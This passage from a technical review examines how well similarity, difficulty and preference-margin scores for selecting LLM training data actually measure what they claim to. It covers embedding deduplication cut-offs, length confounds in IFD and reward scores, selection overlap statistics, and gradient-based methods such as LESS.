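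*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) found that the usual comparison between negating a sentence and restating it varies meaning and wording together, because negation changes one or two words while restatement changes most of them. In all 180 cases, covering 20 sentences and nine configurations, reversing a sentence's meaning moved its embedding less than restating the sentence did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. A fair comparison needs four kinds of edit, illustrated here with invented distances from the original berry question, "Which wild berries are safe to eat?"

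| | One word changed | Most words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Which wild berries are okay to eat?" (0.03) | "Can you name some edible berries that grow wild?" (0.30) |
| Opposite meaning | "Which wild berries are unsafe to eat?" (0.08) | "Can you name some poisonous berries that grow wild?" (0.35) |

Within each column, the reversed question is further away, so this embedding does reflect the change in meaning. The usual test compares the bottom-left cell with the top-right cell and gives the opposite result. When *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* used all four kinds, reversal moved the embedding more than restatement did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

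This corrects a common claim about what embeddings represent, but it doesn't make a deduplication filter safe. A filter applies one cut-off to every pair in the pool, however much the wording differs. In the table, any cut-off loose enough to catch the paraphrase at 0.30 would also delete the reversed question at 0.08. RedundantQA and the sets of three texts use only two of the four kinds of edit: paraphrases that share few words and look-alikes that share many. They show whether wording or meaning has more influence on a score, which is what a filter's developer needs to know, but a low result doesn't prove that the score ignores meaning.

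### Agreement with judgements of meaning

The most favourable evidence for embeddings comes from text that was not written to make them fail. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) used embedding distance to track how much the content of long conversations among language models varied. To validate the distance, they divided the conversations into 1,500 excerpts of ten rounds each and sampled 200 pairs, 40 from each fifth of the range of distances. The only raters were two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Without seeing the distances, they rated how similar each pair was in meaning, from 1 to 5, and how far its main topics overlapped, from 1 to 3.

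| Rank correlation with embedding distance | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | −0.86 | −0.72 |
| Overlap of topic | −0.75 | −0.73 |

The correlations are negative because similar texts should be a short distance apart. They are strong, and the evaluators were consistent when they rated 20 of the pairs again in reverse order. But the two evaluators' ratings of meaning correlated at only 0.78, which is weaker than the correlation between GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings and the embedding distance. The embedding model and GPT-5.6 Sol both come from OpenAI, so they may share some bias in how they compare texts, which would be method variance. Human ratings would help to rule this out.

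The result is also weak evidence that distance reflects meaning as distinct from topic. Claude Opus 5's ratings of meaning and topic were almost equally related to distance, and the coarser scale for topic probably weakened its correlations. Kong and colleagues pooled excerpts from different models and separate conversations, so broad differences between conversations could account for much of the agreement between ratings and distance. Deduplication depends on fine distinctions among the closest pairs, where a score that is accurate over the whole range can still fail. The look-alike tests are therefore more relevant to deduplication, while the study by Kong and colleagues is more relevant to spreading a selection over different subjects.

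Agreement with human ratings also depends on the test's wording. *PTEB* (2025), a benchmark, used a language model to paraphrase standard sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A good paraphrase leaves the ratings valid, yet every embedding model's agreement with the ratings fell on average. Some of the fall may come from paraphrases that altered the meaning. When the paraphrasing was repeated, scores varied little on SICK-R, a large dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.09 points. On BIOSSES, a small set of biomedical sentences, the standard deviation was between 1.0 and 2.2 points, enough to reorder models with similar scores.

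### Similarity and what happens in training

Researchers have tested embeddings for selecting pretraining data on the Pile, a public corpus drawn from many sources. They compared three existing embedding models with two embeddings from a small language model trained on the Pile itself. They clustered the texts and checked whether texts in the same cluster had similar pretraining losses and whether the clusters matched the texts' sources. They then used each embedding to select a varied 200 billion tokens and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on them.

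| Embedding used to diversify the data | Average over 23 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 51.92 |
| USE | 52.85 |
| BERT | 53.07 |
| Average of the small model's token embeddings | 53.13 |
| Gecko | 53.30 |
| Output of the small model | 53.83 |

Averaging token embeddings takes almost no computation, because it only looks up a stored vector for each token, but it beat two of the three existing encoders and nearly matched Gecko. The differences are small, although each figure averages three training runs. More than half of Gecko's gain over random selection came from one benchmark, Lambada, where Gecko scored 40.12 and random selection scored 21.37.

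The three tests also ranked the embeddings differently. Gecko came third at matching clusters to sources, did poorly at grouping texts with similar losses, and came second in the test on trained models. Similar loss is a questionable sign of redundancy, because two unrelated texts can be equally hard to predict. An embedding that groups texts by loss may partly be grouping them by difficulty.

There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to alignment data. A varied pretraining set mainly needs coarse distinctions, such as between code and news, which an average of token embeddings can make even though it ignores word order. Alignment examples often share a format and differ in a few decisive words. Suppose every word had its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The earlier berry question and its copy with "not" added would have a cosine of 7/√(7 × 8)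 = 0.94, while the question and its paraphrase, which share two words, would have a cosine of 2/√(7 × 9) = 0.25. Real vectors for "safe" and "edible" would be closer together, but a single "not" would still have little effect on the average. Pretraining also computes loss on the whole text, whereas alignment training usually computes it only on the response.

For preference pairs, the useful comparison may be between the two responses in each pair. Training with DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response instead of raising it, a problem called likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) scored how similar the preferred and rejected responses are in the model's hidden embeddings. In two standard preference datasets, the pairs with the highest scores contributed most to the displacement, which is evidence of criterion validity. But the score often correlated with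 response length, so the study used a length-normalised version to filter data. Without that correction, the filter would have selected pairs by length as well as similarity.

### Which cells the evidence fills

All of these results belong to the redundancy row of the nine-cell grid, mostly in its lexical and embedding cells. Predictive similarity is related to the information-based cell because it uses model probabilities, but it compares predictions instead of measuring how much one example helps a model predict another. Gradient scores have no column in the grid, so a developer who uses them would need to add one that also includes gradient measures of difficulty and fit.

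Only one of the grid's 36 correlations, the one between lexical and embedding redundancy, has anything close to an estimate on instruction data. It comes from rankings of similarity to a chosen test example, while the grid uses each example's highest similarity to any other in the pool. The RedundantQA results cover all three kinds of method, but they are match rates, which don't show how strongly the scores correlate. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) compares 11 lexical and embedding measures with the performance of trained models, but it scores whole datasets, so it doesn't estimate any of the grid's correlations either.

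None of this work provides data for the difficulty and fit rows, so it can't show whether any similarity score would pass the within-method test.

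## What tests of informativeness measures have found

The grid has even fewer entries for difficulty and fit than for redundancy. A short search found no published study that correlates perplexity, IFD, reward scores and length on one pool of alignment data, and no factor analysis of them. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) uses a related technique, principal component analysis, to replace its correlated ratings of data quality with uncorrelated combinations before selecting data. For example, data rated high for educational value is usually rated high for information quality too. Removing this overlap doesn't show what each rating measures.

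Most of the evidence comes from studies that sort examples by a score and look at what else differs between the high-scoring and low-scoring groups. Response length is often one of the differences.

### Response ratio and prompt-response similarity

*"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, by Vladimir Necula, David Gvadzabia and Sofia Serrano, is the most thorough of these studies. It compares four measures: total length, response ratio (response length divided by prompt length), the cosine similarity between the prompt and response embeddings, and the average rarity of the words in the response. In the nine-cell grid, cosine similarity is the embedding measure of fit and word rarity is the lexical measure of difficulty. Total length and response ratio would be nuisance variables.

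Necula and colleagues took about 275,000 examples, a tenth of the training data, from each of two instruction datasets, Natural Instructions and FLAN. They sorted each dataset's examples by each of four measures and split them into low, middle and high bins with roughly equal numbers of tokens. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B on each bin for three epochs, for a total of 48 runs. Twelve times in each run, they measured perplexity on held-out examples and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the model's answers to 100 held-out prompts.

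Response ratio predicted perplexity most consistently, and its high bin did clearly better than the other two bins. The cosine also looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN its middle bin did best. To find out why, Necula and colleagues counted where the examples with the highest response ratios fell when sorted by the other measures.

| Share of high-ratio examples (%) | Natural Instructions: middle bin | High bin | FLAN: middle bin | High bin |
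|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by cosine | 32.4 | 48.7 | 49.2 | 20.0 |
| Sorted by word rarity | 26.8 | 39.2 | 29.9 | 52.5 |
| Sorted by length | 24.6 | 6.6 | 9.9 | 4.5 |

In both datasets, the best cosine bin was the one with the most high-ratio examples. But the number of high-ratio examples does not explain the results for word rarity, because on FLAN the high-rarity bin held more than half of them and still did not give the lowest perplexity.

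The bins hold equal numbers of tokens, not examples, so each bin's share of all examples would be a fairer baseline for these percentages than a third. For instance, if a pool had 100 examples of 50 tokens and 10 of 500, splitting it by length into two halves of 5,000 tokens would put 91 per cent of the examples in the half with the shorter examples, whatever their response ratios.

Necula and colleagues did another 24 runs to separate the two measures. They removed the high bin of one measure, sorted the remaining examples by the other and trained on the new bins. On FLAN with Qwen, removing the high-ratio examples ended the middle cosine bin's advantage, and the high cosine bin did better. Removing the high-cosine examples hardly changed the results for response ratio. They concluded that response ratio was the main factor and that it explained part of the cosine's apparent value.

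The two removals were not equally severe, however. Removing the high cosine bin left about 80 per cent of FLAN's high-ratio examples in place, so the results for response ratio were unlikely to change much. Natural Instructions provides a harder test, because the same step removes nearly half of its high-ratio examples. The FLAN result also suggests that the cosine has some value independent of response ratio, which the uneven spread of high-ratio examples had hidden. Comparing high-cosine and low-cosine examples within narrow bands of response ratio would test this more directly.

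Response ratio may work mainly because it measures how much supervision each example contains. In FLAN, the median high-ratio example has a 44-token prompt and a 24.5-token answer, while the medians in the other bins are 113.5 and 3. By these medians, answers make up about 36 per cent of the tokens in the high bin and 3 per cent in the others. The model learns mostly from the answers, but the budget also counts prompts, so the high bin provides over ten times as many answer tokens for the same budget. In one high-ratio example, the model has to write a positive Yelp review, and in a low-ratio one, it has to classify the sentiment of a long review. The review it writes may not be more informative per token than the word "positive". Giving each bin the same number of answer tokens would test whether high-ratio answers are more informative per token.

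The study used a single random seed and one run per bin, so its confidence intervals for perplexity, which are too narrow to see on the plots, can't include the variation between training runs. The confidence intervals for the judge's scores overlapped heavily, although the high-ratio bin was toward the top in all four combinations of model and dataset. If grades on the ten-point scale had a standard deviation of 3, an average over 100 answers would have a standard error of 0.3, enough to hide a modest difference. Necula and colleagues expected the judge's scores to separate the bins only weakly this early in training, and their results may not hold for longer runs.

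### Length in other scores

Scores based on a model's probabilities also vary with text length. *MIRA* (2026), which presents a method for selecting data for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and alignment training), found that perplexity scores fell sharply as texts became longer, partly because later tokens have more context to help predict them. Liu and colleagues saw the same tendency when they selected for high perplexity and got very short responses.

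IFD can favour long responses because it averages the prompt's effect over every token. Suppose a prompt makes a response 12 nats easier to predict in total, mostly by determining how it begins. If the response has 20 tokens, the average is 0.6 nats per token and the perplexity ratio is 0.55. If it has 300 tokens, the average is 0.04 nats and the ratio is 0.96. A filter that keeps the highest ratios below 1 would select the longer response over the shorter one. *T-SHIRT* (2025) reports that more than 20 per cent of response tokens in existing instruction datasets are uninformative, and that leaving them out changes IFD scores significantly.

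Length could also explain some of the evidence that IFD is reliable. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues found that small and large models agreed on IFD, and inferred that examples with high IFD are probably difficult for any model. But a response is about equally long for every model, so a score that partly measured length would also agree across models.

Reward scores appear less sensitive to length, at least in one dataset. *PIKA* (2025) scored five responses to each of 5,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward, or about 10 per cent shared variance. Preferred responses were on average 7.5 per cent longer than rejected ones. The longest response scored highest for 30.8 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Length was clearly not the main influence on this reward model, but selecting the top responses would still favour longer ones.

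The relationship between response length and model performance varies by subject. *OpenDataArena* (2025) trained models on more than 120 datasets and compared the models' results with the datasets' average response lengths. The rank correlation was 0.81 for mathematics, 0.40 overall and −0.29 for code. A score that partly measured length could therefore look valid on mathematics data and misleading on code. These correlations compare whole datasets, so they don't show that longer responses are better within one dataset. The datasets also aren't independent. *OpenDataArena* traced the origins of 70 leading datasets and found a network of 411 datasets with 941 links between them.

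### Agreement with ratings

Ratings by language models provide some evidence of convergent validity for IFD. In *From Quantity to Quality*, Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate 100 instructions from the top 5 per cent of the Alpaca dataset by IFD and 100 from the bottom 5 per cent. The high-IFD instructions generally scored higher on scope, complexity, depth and knowledge required, as expected if IFD measures difficulty. They also scored lower on clarity, which fits the rival interpretation that a high IFD indicates an unclear instruction. Because the test compared only the two extremes, it provides little evidence about examples near a typical cut-off.

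*Fixing It in Post* (2025) compared reward scores with ratings of prompt quality in the Tülu and SmolTalk datasets. In single-turn conversations, prompts rated "excellent" mostly received rewards between 1 and 5, while those rated "good" mainly received rewards between −5 and 1. The reward was supposed to measure the response, so this could mean that good prompts lead to good responses or that the reward model partly scores the prompt. In multi-turn conversations, most rewards were at the maximum of 5, including some for conversations with poor prompts. So many ties would weaken the reward's correlation with any other score, whatever the reward measures.

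### One gradient pattern for four scores

The broadest comparison of informativeness scores looks at their relation to a model's gradients instead of to each other. In *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, Li and colleagues took the 200 highest-scoring and 200 lowest-scoring examples from the WizardLM dataset by each of four scores:

- IFD
- InsTag complexity, the number of topic and task tags that a model assigns to an instruction
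- a difficulty rating from GPT-4o
- a reward model's score for the response.

They then calculated the gradients that these examples produced in the attention layers of Qwen2.5-7B, which combine information from different tokens. Each gradient is a matrix, and linear algebra can split a matrix into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The nuclear norm adds up the strengths, so it measures the overall size of the update. Effective rank measures how many directions the update uses:

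effective rank = exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ),

where pⱼ is direction j's share of the total strength. Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one has 97 per cent of the strength and the other three have 1 per cent each, it is 1.2.

The table shows the results for one of the four types of attention matrix, the value projection.

| Score used to form the groups | Nuclear norm: high group | Low group | Effective rank: high group | Low group |
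|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | 2.5 | 10.9 | 110.9 | 13.6 |
| InsTag complexity | 3.1 | 7.6 | 120.7 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4o difficulty | 3.1 | 6.8 | 114.9 | 19.1 |
| Reward | 2.1 | 7.8 | 113.2 | 36.9 |

For every score, the high group produced smaller updates that used more directions, and the other three types of matrix showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues concluded that the four scores can be unified through the gradients. On Magpie, a cleaner dataset, the groups split by GPT-4o's difficulty ratings barely differed in nuclear norm (3.0 against 3.1), and the gap in effective rank was much smaller (118.0 against 102.7).

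The scores could share a pattern because they measure one construct, or because something else correlates with all of them. Length is a strong candidate, because longer examples should have both higher effective ranks and smaller gradients. The gradient of an attention matrix is a sum with one term per token position, and each term adds at most one to the rank, so the gradient from a 15-token example can't have an effective rank above 15. Xia and colleagues found that longer responses also tend to have smaller gradients, because the loss is averaged over the response and the contributions of different tokens partly cancel. The main comparison by Li and colleagues did not match the groups on length.

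The smaller updates are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the common construct is difficulty. A harder response should usually produce a larger gradient than an easier one of the same length, because the model's predictions are further from the correct tokens. The high groups produced smaller gradients, even when GPT-4o had rated them as more difficult.

Even without a confound such as length, a shared pattern wouldn't show that the four scores agree. Two scores can each correlate at 0.7 with effective rank and at 0 with each other, if each reflects a different cause of a high rank. Correlations between the scores, or the number of examples common to the four high groups, would measure their agreement directly.

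Li and colleagues compared difficult mathematics problems with easier ones, using responses from a single reasoning model, and found the same direction of difference in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The pattern therefore isn't specific to one model. However, harder problems usually need longer reasoning, and repeating the test on other models can't remove that confound. Comparing high and low groups with the same distribution of reasoning lengths would show how much of the gap remains.

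### Does a larger margin make a preference pair more informative?

If a margin measured how informative a preference pair is, pairs should become steadily more useful, or steadily less useful, as the margin rises. Published results are mixed. Huang and colleagues cite two studies that improved models by choosing pairs with large explicit margins, and one that did so by choosing pairs with small implicit margins. These findings may be compatible, because a pair can have a large explicit margin and a small implicit one.

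Alignment potential subtracts the implicit margin from the explicit one, so it favours pairs whose explicit margin is large relative to their implicit margin. Huang and colleagues tested it by using it to select the top 40 per cent of a preference dataset, about 24,000 pairs. Compared with random selection, this raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for another. Selecting by either margin alone also beat random selection, though by less.

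In another experiment, they generated new pairs and added 10,000 to the training data, selecting them by either alignment potential or explicit margin. The table gives the resulting length-corrected win rates.

| Model and training method | Explicit margin | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 39.97 | 42.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 41.12 | 43.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DPO | 63.32 | 63.88 |
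| Gemma-2-9B, SimPO | 66.78 | 66.85 |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so a win rate near 40 per cent has a standard error of about 1.7 points if each question is scored as a win or a loss. The gains on Llama are promising, but those on Gemma are too small to be evidence of an improvement.

Alignment potential also has an advantage in any comparison with its own components, because extreme values of β reduce it to one margin or the other. If a developer tunes β on the benchmark used for the comparison, alignment potential is very unlikely to do worse than either component. Huang and colleagues also prove that choosing the pairs with the largest gaps more than halves the number of training steps needed. But the proof uses the true reward and a version of the gap without the separate absolute values, so it supports the general idea more than the metric itself.

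Qi and colleagues kept the 10 per cent of pairs with the smallest signed implicit margins and trained reward models on them. On the Skywork preference dataset, these models scored 0.759 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better response. Models trained on randomly selected pairs scored 0.719, and those trained on the full dataset scored 0.781. Selecting the longest pairs gave a score of 0.730, about 28 per cent of the method's gain over random selection. Dividing each response's implicit reward by its length before calculating the margin reduced the method's score to 0.742. The method does more than pick long responses, but part of its advantage may depend on length.

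The gain also varied by subject. Selecting examples with small margins raised the score on difficult chat questions from 0.643 with random selection to 0.779, but lowered the score on reasoning questions from 0.634 to 0.614. Small-margin examples were therefore not consistently more informative, even within this one dataset.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied the explicit margin more systematically. They generated 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each prompt's rewards. They kept the lowest-scoring response, the highest-scoring one, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These seven responses form 21 pairs. They trained four models on each kind of pair, for a total of 84 trained models.

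Widening the score margin between the preferred and rejected responses improved results up to a point, then worsened them. In most cases, the best results came from preferring the response at μ + 2σ over the one at μ − 2σ. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.18 per cent, about 3 points higher than pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave only 34.63 per cent. The widest pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best models, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting.

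They also tried responses three and four standard deviations from the mean and found no real difference from using the extremes. This was almost inevitable because, if rewards are normally distributed, about three-quarters of sets of 200 responses contain nothing above μ + 3σ, so the response closest to that point is usually the highest-scoring one.

A margin also does not show where the two responses fall on the reward scale. The pairs (μ + 2σ, μ), (μ + σ, μ − σ) and (μ, μ − 2σ) all have a margin of 2σ, but their preferred responses differ in quality. With the rejected response fixed at μ − 2σ, models improved as the preferred response's reward rose. The improvement could come from the wider margin, the better preferred response or both.

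These studies disagree partly because they tested different decisions. Xiao and colleagues chose which two responses to pair for a given prompt, while Huang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues chose which existing pairs to keep. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 for one prompt and 2 for another, the pairs Xiao and colleagues recommend have margins of 2 and 8. A filter for large margins would keep the second pair and drop the first, although each is the best available for its prompt. Large margins could therefore be useful for choosing a pair for a given prompt without identifying the most useful prompts.

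A direct test of alignment potential would vary the explicit and implicit margins separately. A developer could take pairs from prompts with similar reward spreads and divide them into four groups, one for each combination of large or small explicit and implicit margins. The developer would then match the groups on length and train a model on each. If alignment potential is a valid measure, pairs with large explicit and small implicit margins should produce the best model, and pairs with small explicit and large implicit margins should produce the worst.

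## Whether different scores keep different data

Two scores can correlate well and still select mostly different examples, because a filter that keeps only a few examples uses only the top of each ranking. If two normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.5 and each is used to select the top 10 per cent of examples, the two selections share about 32 per cent of their examples, which is a Jaccard overlap of 0.19.

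If two unrelated scores each keep a fraction b of the pool, they share a fraction b of their picks by chance, and their expected Jaccard overlap is about

J = b / (2 − b).

For a budget of 10 per cent, this is 0.05. The table shows how the overlap changes with the budget when the correlation is held at 0.5.

| Share of pool kept | Picks shared | Jaccard overlap | Jaccard overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
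| 1% | 13% | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 24% | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 32% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 92% | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The overlap of 0.86 in the last row is only slightly higher than the 0.82 that unrelated scores would produce, and the two discarded tenths share only 32 per cent of their examples. When a filter removes a small part of a pool, a developer should compare the examples that each score removes.

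Two selections can also overlap less than they would by chance. *SPICE* (2026), a selection method that penalises conflict between examples, kept 10 per cent of a pool of over 90,000. Its selection had a Jaccard overlap of 0.05 with a random one, as the formula predicts, but only 0.02 with IFD's. For normally distributed scores, an overlap of 0.02 would correspond to a correlation of about −0.3 between the two scores.

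The highest overlap a developer can expect is often well below 1. Gu and colleagues found that rewording the target prompts left LESS selections with an average overlap of only 0.48 on Llama, so a different score can hardly be expected to match LESS more closely. Low overlap is also not an advantage in itself. *DeGMatch* (2026) selected 10,000 reasoning examples for each of several mathematics benchmarks. The selections for two competitions, AIME and HMMT, overlapped by 0.27, and those for AIME and the MATH500 benchmark by 0.12. TAROT, a rival method, produced even lower overlap between targets but did not outperform the best methods that ignore the target.

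### One cut-off, seven embedding models

Deduplication usually uses a cut-off instead of a budget, so the choice of score can affect how many examples are removed as well as which ones. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), a benchmark of idioms in different languages, scored 18,785 matched pairs with two embedding models. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.78, but the same cut-off kept very different numbers of pairs.

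Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCenter*, found a much larger problem in a library of 216,938 "skills", texts that tell an AI agent how to do a task. They looked for near-duplicates using a cosine cut-off of 0.9 with seven embedding models (22 million to 8 billion parameters). The share of skills flagged ranged from 49 to 93 per cent, depending on the model. The researchers inspected pairs with high similarity and found distinct skills on related topics.

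Lexical methods gave far lower figures. About 4.5 per cent of the skills had exactly the same text as another skill, ignoring formatting, and MinHash flagged 11.5 per cent at a cut-off of 0.8. Sha and colleagues reported the MinHash figure as a lower bound because the method misses paraphrases. Nearly all the MinHash matches were among skills collected from GitHub and an online marketplace, which make up 47 per cent of the library. A language model wrote the rest from separate sources, and MinHash flagged fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those. An embedding model that flags 93 per cent of the whole library must flag at least 87 per cent of the skills written by the language model.

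A very low error rate per pair is enough to produce such results. Each skill has 216,937 possible partners. If unrelated pairs pass the cut-off independently with probability p, the share of skills with at least one false match is

1 − (1 − p)²¹⁶’⁹³⁷.

This is 51 per cent if p is one in 300,000 and 89 per cent if it is one in 100,000. The same cut-off would therefore remove a larger share of a larger pool, even if its data were no more repetitive.

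The rule used to match duplicates greatly affects how many real user prompts count as duplicates. On 13,197 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a duplicate rate of 5.8 per cent for exact matching and 31.3 per cent for MinHash with a cut-off of 0.9.

A fixed similarity cut-off gives different results with different embedding models, partly because the models place unrelated texts at different distances. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) found that random pairs of queries had an average cosine similarity of about 0 with MiniLM and between 0.69 and 0.76 with gte-base. The cut-off of 0.55 it used with MiniLM would have accepted essentially every pair with gte-base.

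### Moving the cut-off

Even with one embedding model, there may be no right cut-off. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a system that splits sentences into separate claims for fact-checking and flags claims that repeat one another, using a cosine cut-off of 0.92. Lowering the cut-off to 0.80 raised the share of flagged claims by 10 to 11 percentage points, but matched claims as different as "X was born in 1921" and "X reigned from 1927". Raising it to 0.95 reduced the share by 2 to 3 points, but missed repeats such as "X said Y" and "According to X, Y".

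Those repeats have cosine similarities of about 0.93 to 0.95, but a claim that John Smith chaired a committee and a claim that he approved a resolution can reach 0.94. Any cut-off low enough to catch all the repeats would also count these two different claims as repeats.

Tran and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the embedding model. Across 35,200 outputs, quality scores based on E5-base and BGE-large had a correlation of 0.93. But in a test on 100 examples, replacing BGE-large with E5-base in the system's internal checks cut the share of outputs that passed from 90 to 45 per cent, even though the final outputs were equally good by the external measure.

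The best cut-off also depends on which error is worse. Reflection AI lowers its cut-off from 0.95 to 0.80 when either sample comes from an evaluation. Deleting a useful training example is usually a small loss, but a leaked test question can make a model look better than it is.

### Calibrating each model on labelled pairs

Calibration converts each model's cosines to a common scale. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) tested it on six embedding models, using sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The models ranked the pairs about equally well, and their rank correlations with the human ratings were between 0.81 and 0.86. People rated 24.5 per cent of the pairs at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. A cosine cut-off of 0.8 accepted 17.5 per cent of pairs with one model and 84.5 per cent with another.

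The procedure has four steps for each model:

1. Calculate the cosine s for each pair in a set that people have rated.
2. Fit an increasing curve from cosines to ratings, such as g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b))), choosing a and b to minimise the squared error.
3. Choose a cut-off t on the human scale and convert it to a cosine: s = [ln(t / (1 − t)) − b] / a.
4. On new pairs, check the precision, which is the share of accepted pairs that people consider similar.

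Suppose the fitted values are a = 20 and b = −17 for one model, and a = 8 and b = −4.8 for another. A cut-off of 0.8 on the human scale then corresponds to a cosine of 0.92 for the first model and 0.77 for the second. In Tacheny's test, a cut-off of 0.8 had a precision of 29 to 73 per cent on raw cosines, depending on the model, and 79 to 86 per cent after calibration.

Calibrating scores with an increasing curve never reverses the order of two sentence pairs, so it cannot correct a bad ranking. A model that scores a question as more similar to its negation than to its paraphrase will still do so after calibration. Any two of the six models ranked two sentence pairs in opposite orders in 8 to 15 per cent of comparisons.

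The calibrated scale also depends on the ratings used to calibrate it. Tacheny found that calibrated values no longer matched human ratings on two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions, although the models remained comparable with one another. For deduplication, annotators should therefore judge whether deleting one example would lose content, not whether two texts are similar in general.

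The labelled pairs should also come from the pool itself. Suppose a cut-off accepts 70 per cent of true duplicates and 4 per cent of other pairs. Its precision is 85 per cent if 24.5 per cent of pairs are duplicates, but below 2 per cent if only 1 pair in 1,000 is. A developer can avoid this error by labelling a sample of the pairs the filter would act on. With 100 such pairs, a precision of 85 per cent has a standard error of about 3.6 points.

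In some tasks, other checks can substitute for human labels. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) looks for pairs of program functions that pass four separate checks. For each embedding model, it uses the highest cut-off that still keeps the maximum number of such pairs. Most alignment data has no comparable checks, although problems with verified answers might allow a similar method.

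### Different examples, similar gradients

Two filters can choose different examples and still push a model in a similar direction. The best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose method, LESSER, runs LESS with output-layer gradients instead of full ones, so it needs no backward pass through the model. They tested it on a pool of 197,196 instruction-response examples, with four models and five target tasks.

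They first compared how individual examples rank under the two kinds of gradient, using up to 3,000 examples for each of the 20 model-task combinations. The median rank correlation was 0.52, and it rose to 0.65 when they added the gradients of half the model's layers.

The selections agreed much less than the correlation of 0.52 suggests. LESS and LESSER each chose 5,000 examples, and their average Jaccard overlap was between 0.03 and 0.05, depending on the model. Chance would give 0.013, and two normally distributed scores with that correlation would give about 0.11. But the correlation and the overlap come from different comparisons. The correlation was measured with both gradients taken from the same untrained base model, while LESS made its selections using its usual gradients from four stages of training. Both methods also chose examples for each target question in turn, so no single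 ranking determined the selections.

In a reinforcement learning test, rankings of 1,835 problems by full gradients and by output-layer gradients had a correlation of 0.69, and each ranking was used to select 256 problems. The two selections shared 69 per cent of their problems, whereas normally distributed scores with the same correlation would share about 50 per cent. A correlation can therefore overstate or understate how much two selections overlap.

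To compare the training signal, Zhang and colleagues drew batches of 128 examples from each selection and calculated each batch's gradient in the base model. Even the gradients of random batches had a median cosine of 0.81 with one another, because most training examples push the model partly in a common direction, so they subtracted the average gradient of random batches and compared what remained.

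| Batches compared with LESS batches | Median alignment |
|---|---|
| Other batches from the same LESS selection | 0.53 |
| LESSER | 0.29 |
| RDS+, which compares hidden states | 0.03 |
| Random selection | About 0 |

Averaging explains how batches can align when they have few examples in common. If the gradients of two examples from one selection have an average alignment of c, two separate batches of n examples have an alignment of about

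n·c / [1 + (n − 1)·c].

The same formula gives the reliability of an average of several measurements. For batches of 128 with an alignment of 0.53, c is only about 0.009. Individual examples are almost unrelated, but averaging a batch cancels most of their differences and leaves a weak common direction.

By the same reasoning, 0.29 understates the agreement, since two batches from one LESS selection reach only 0.53. For each model and task, Zhang and colleagues divided the alignment between the two methods by the alignment within LESS, and found median ratios of 0.58 to 0.66 across several batch sizes. The two methods therefore push the model in clearly related but not identical directions.

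Benchmark scores for models trained on the two selections differed by 1.3 points on average, over 60 combinations of model, task and budget. Scores with LESSER differed from those with RDS+ by an average of 2.2 points, and from those with random selection by 2.6. The last figure falls to about 1.9 without one unstable result, in which OLMo 3 scored 28.7 on school mathematics after training on random data and 73.6 after training on LESSER's selection.

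### When matching gradients are not enough

A small average difference is weak evidence of agreement if the choice of data hardly affects the result. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, all four methods scored within 1.3 points of one another for every model at the two larger budgets. Differences were clearer with a small budget of 1,000 examples for a multilingual question-answering task, where LESS scored 3.1 points higher than LESSER on one Llama model and 4.4 points higher on the other.

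Gradients also predict changes in loss more directly than changes in behaviour. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) divided a pool into ten groups by closeness to the target examples and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each. Closeness as measured by LESS reliably predicted loss on the target examples. But on four of five tasks, the closest group according to an ordinary embedding model gave better benchmark results than the closest group according to LESS, despite much higher loss.

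The gradient comparison of LESS and LESSER covers only the start of training. This limitation is less serious because both methods achieved over 80 per cent of their largest reduction in target loss within the first 10 of 80 training steps. The choice of which parameters to update matters more. *One Algorithm, Two Goals* (Chen, Yang and Wu, 2026) shows that a gradient score for the whole model includes contributions from parameters that training may leave frozen. Suppose the target gradient is (2, 1), and two examples have gradients (1, −1) and (0, 1.5). Their inner products with the target are 1 and 1.5, so the second example ranks higher. If training updates only the first parameter, the inner products become 2 and 0, and the first example ranks higher.

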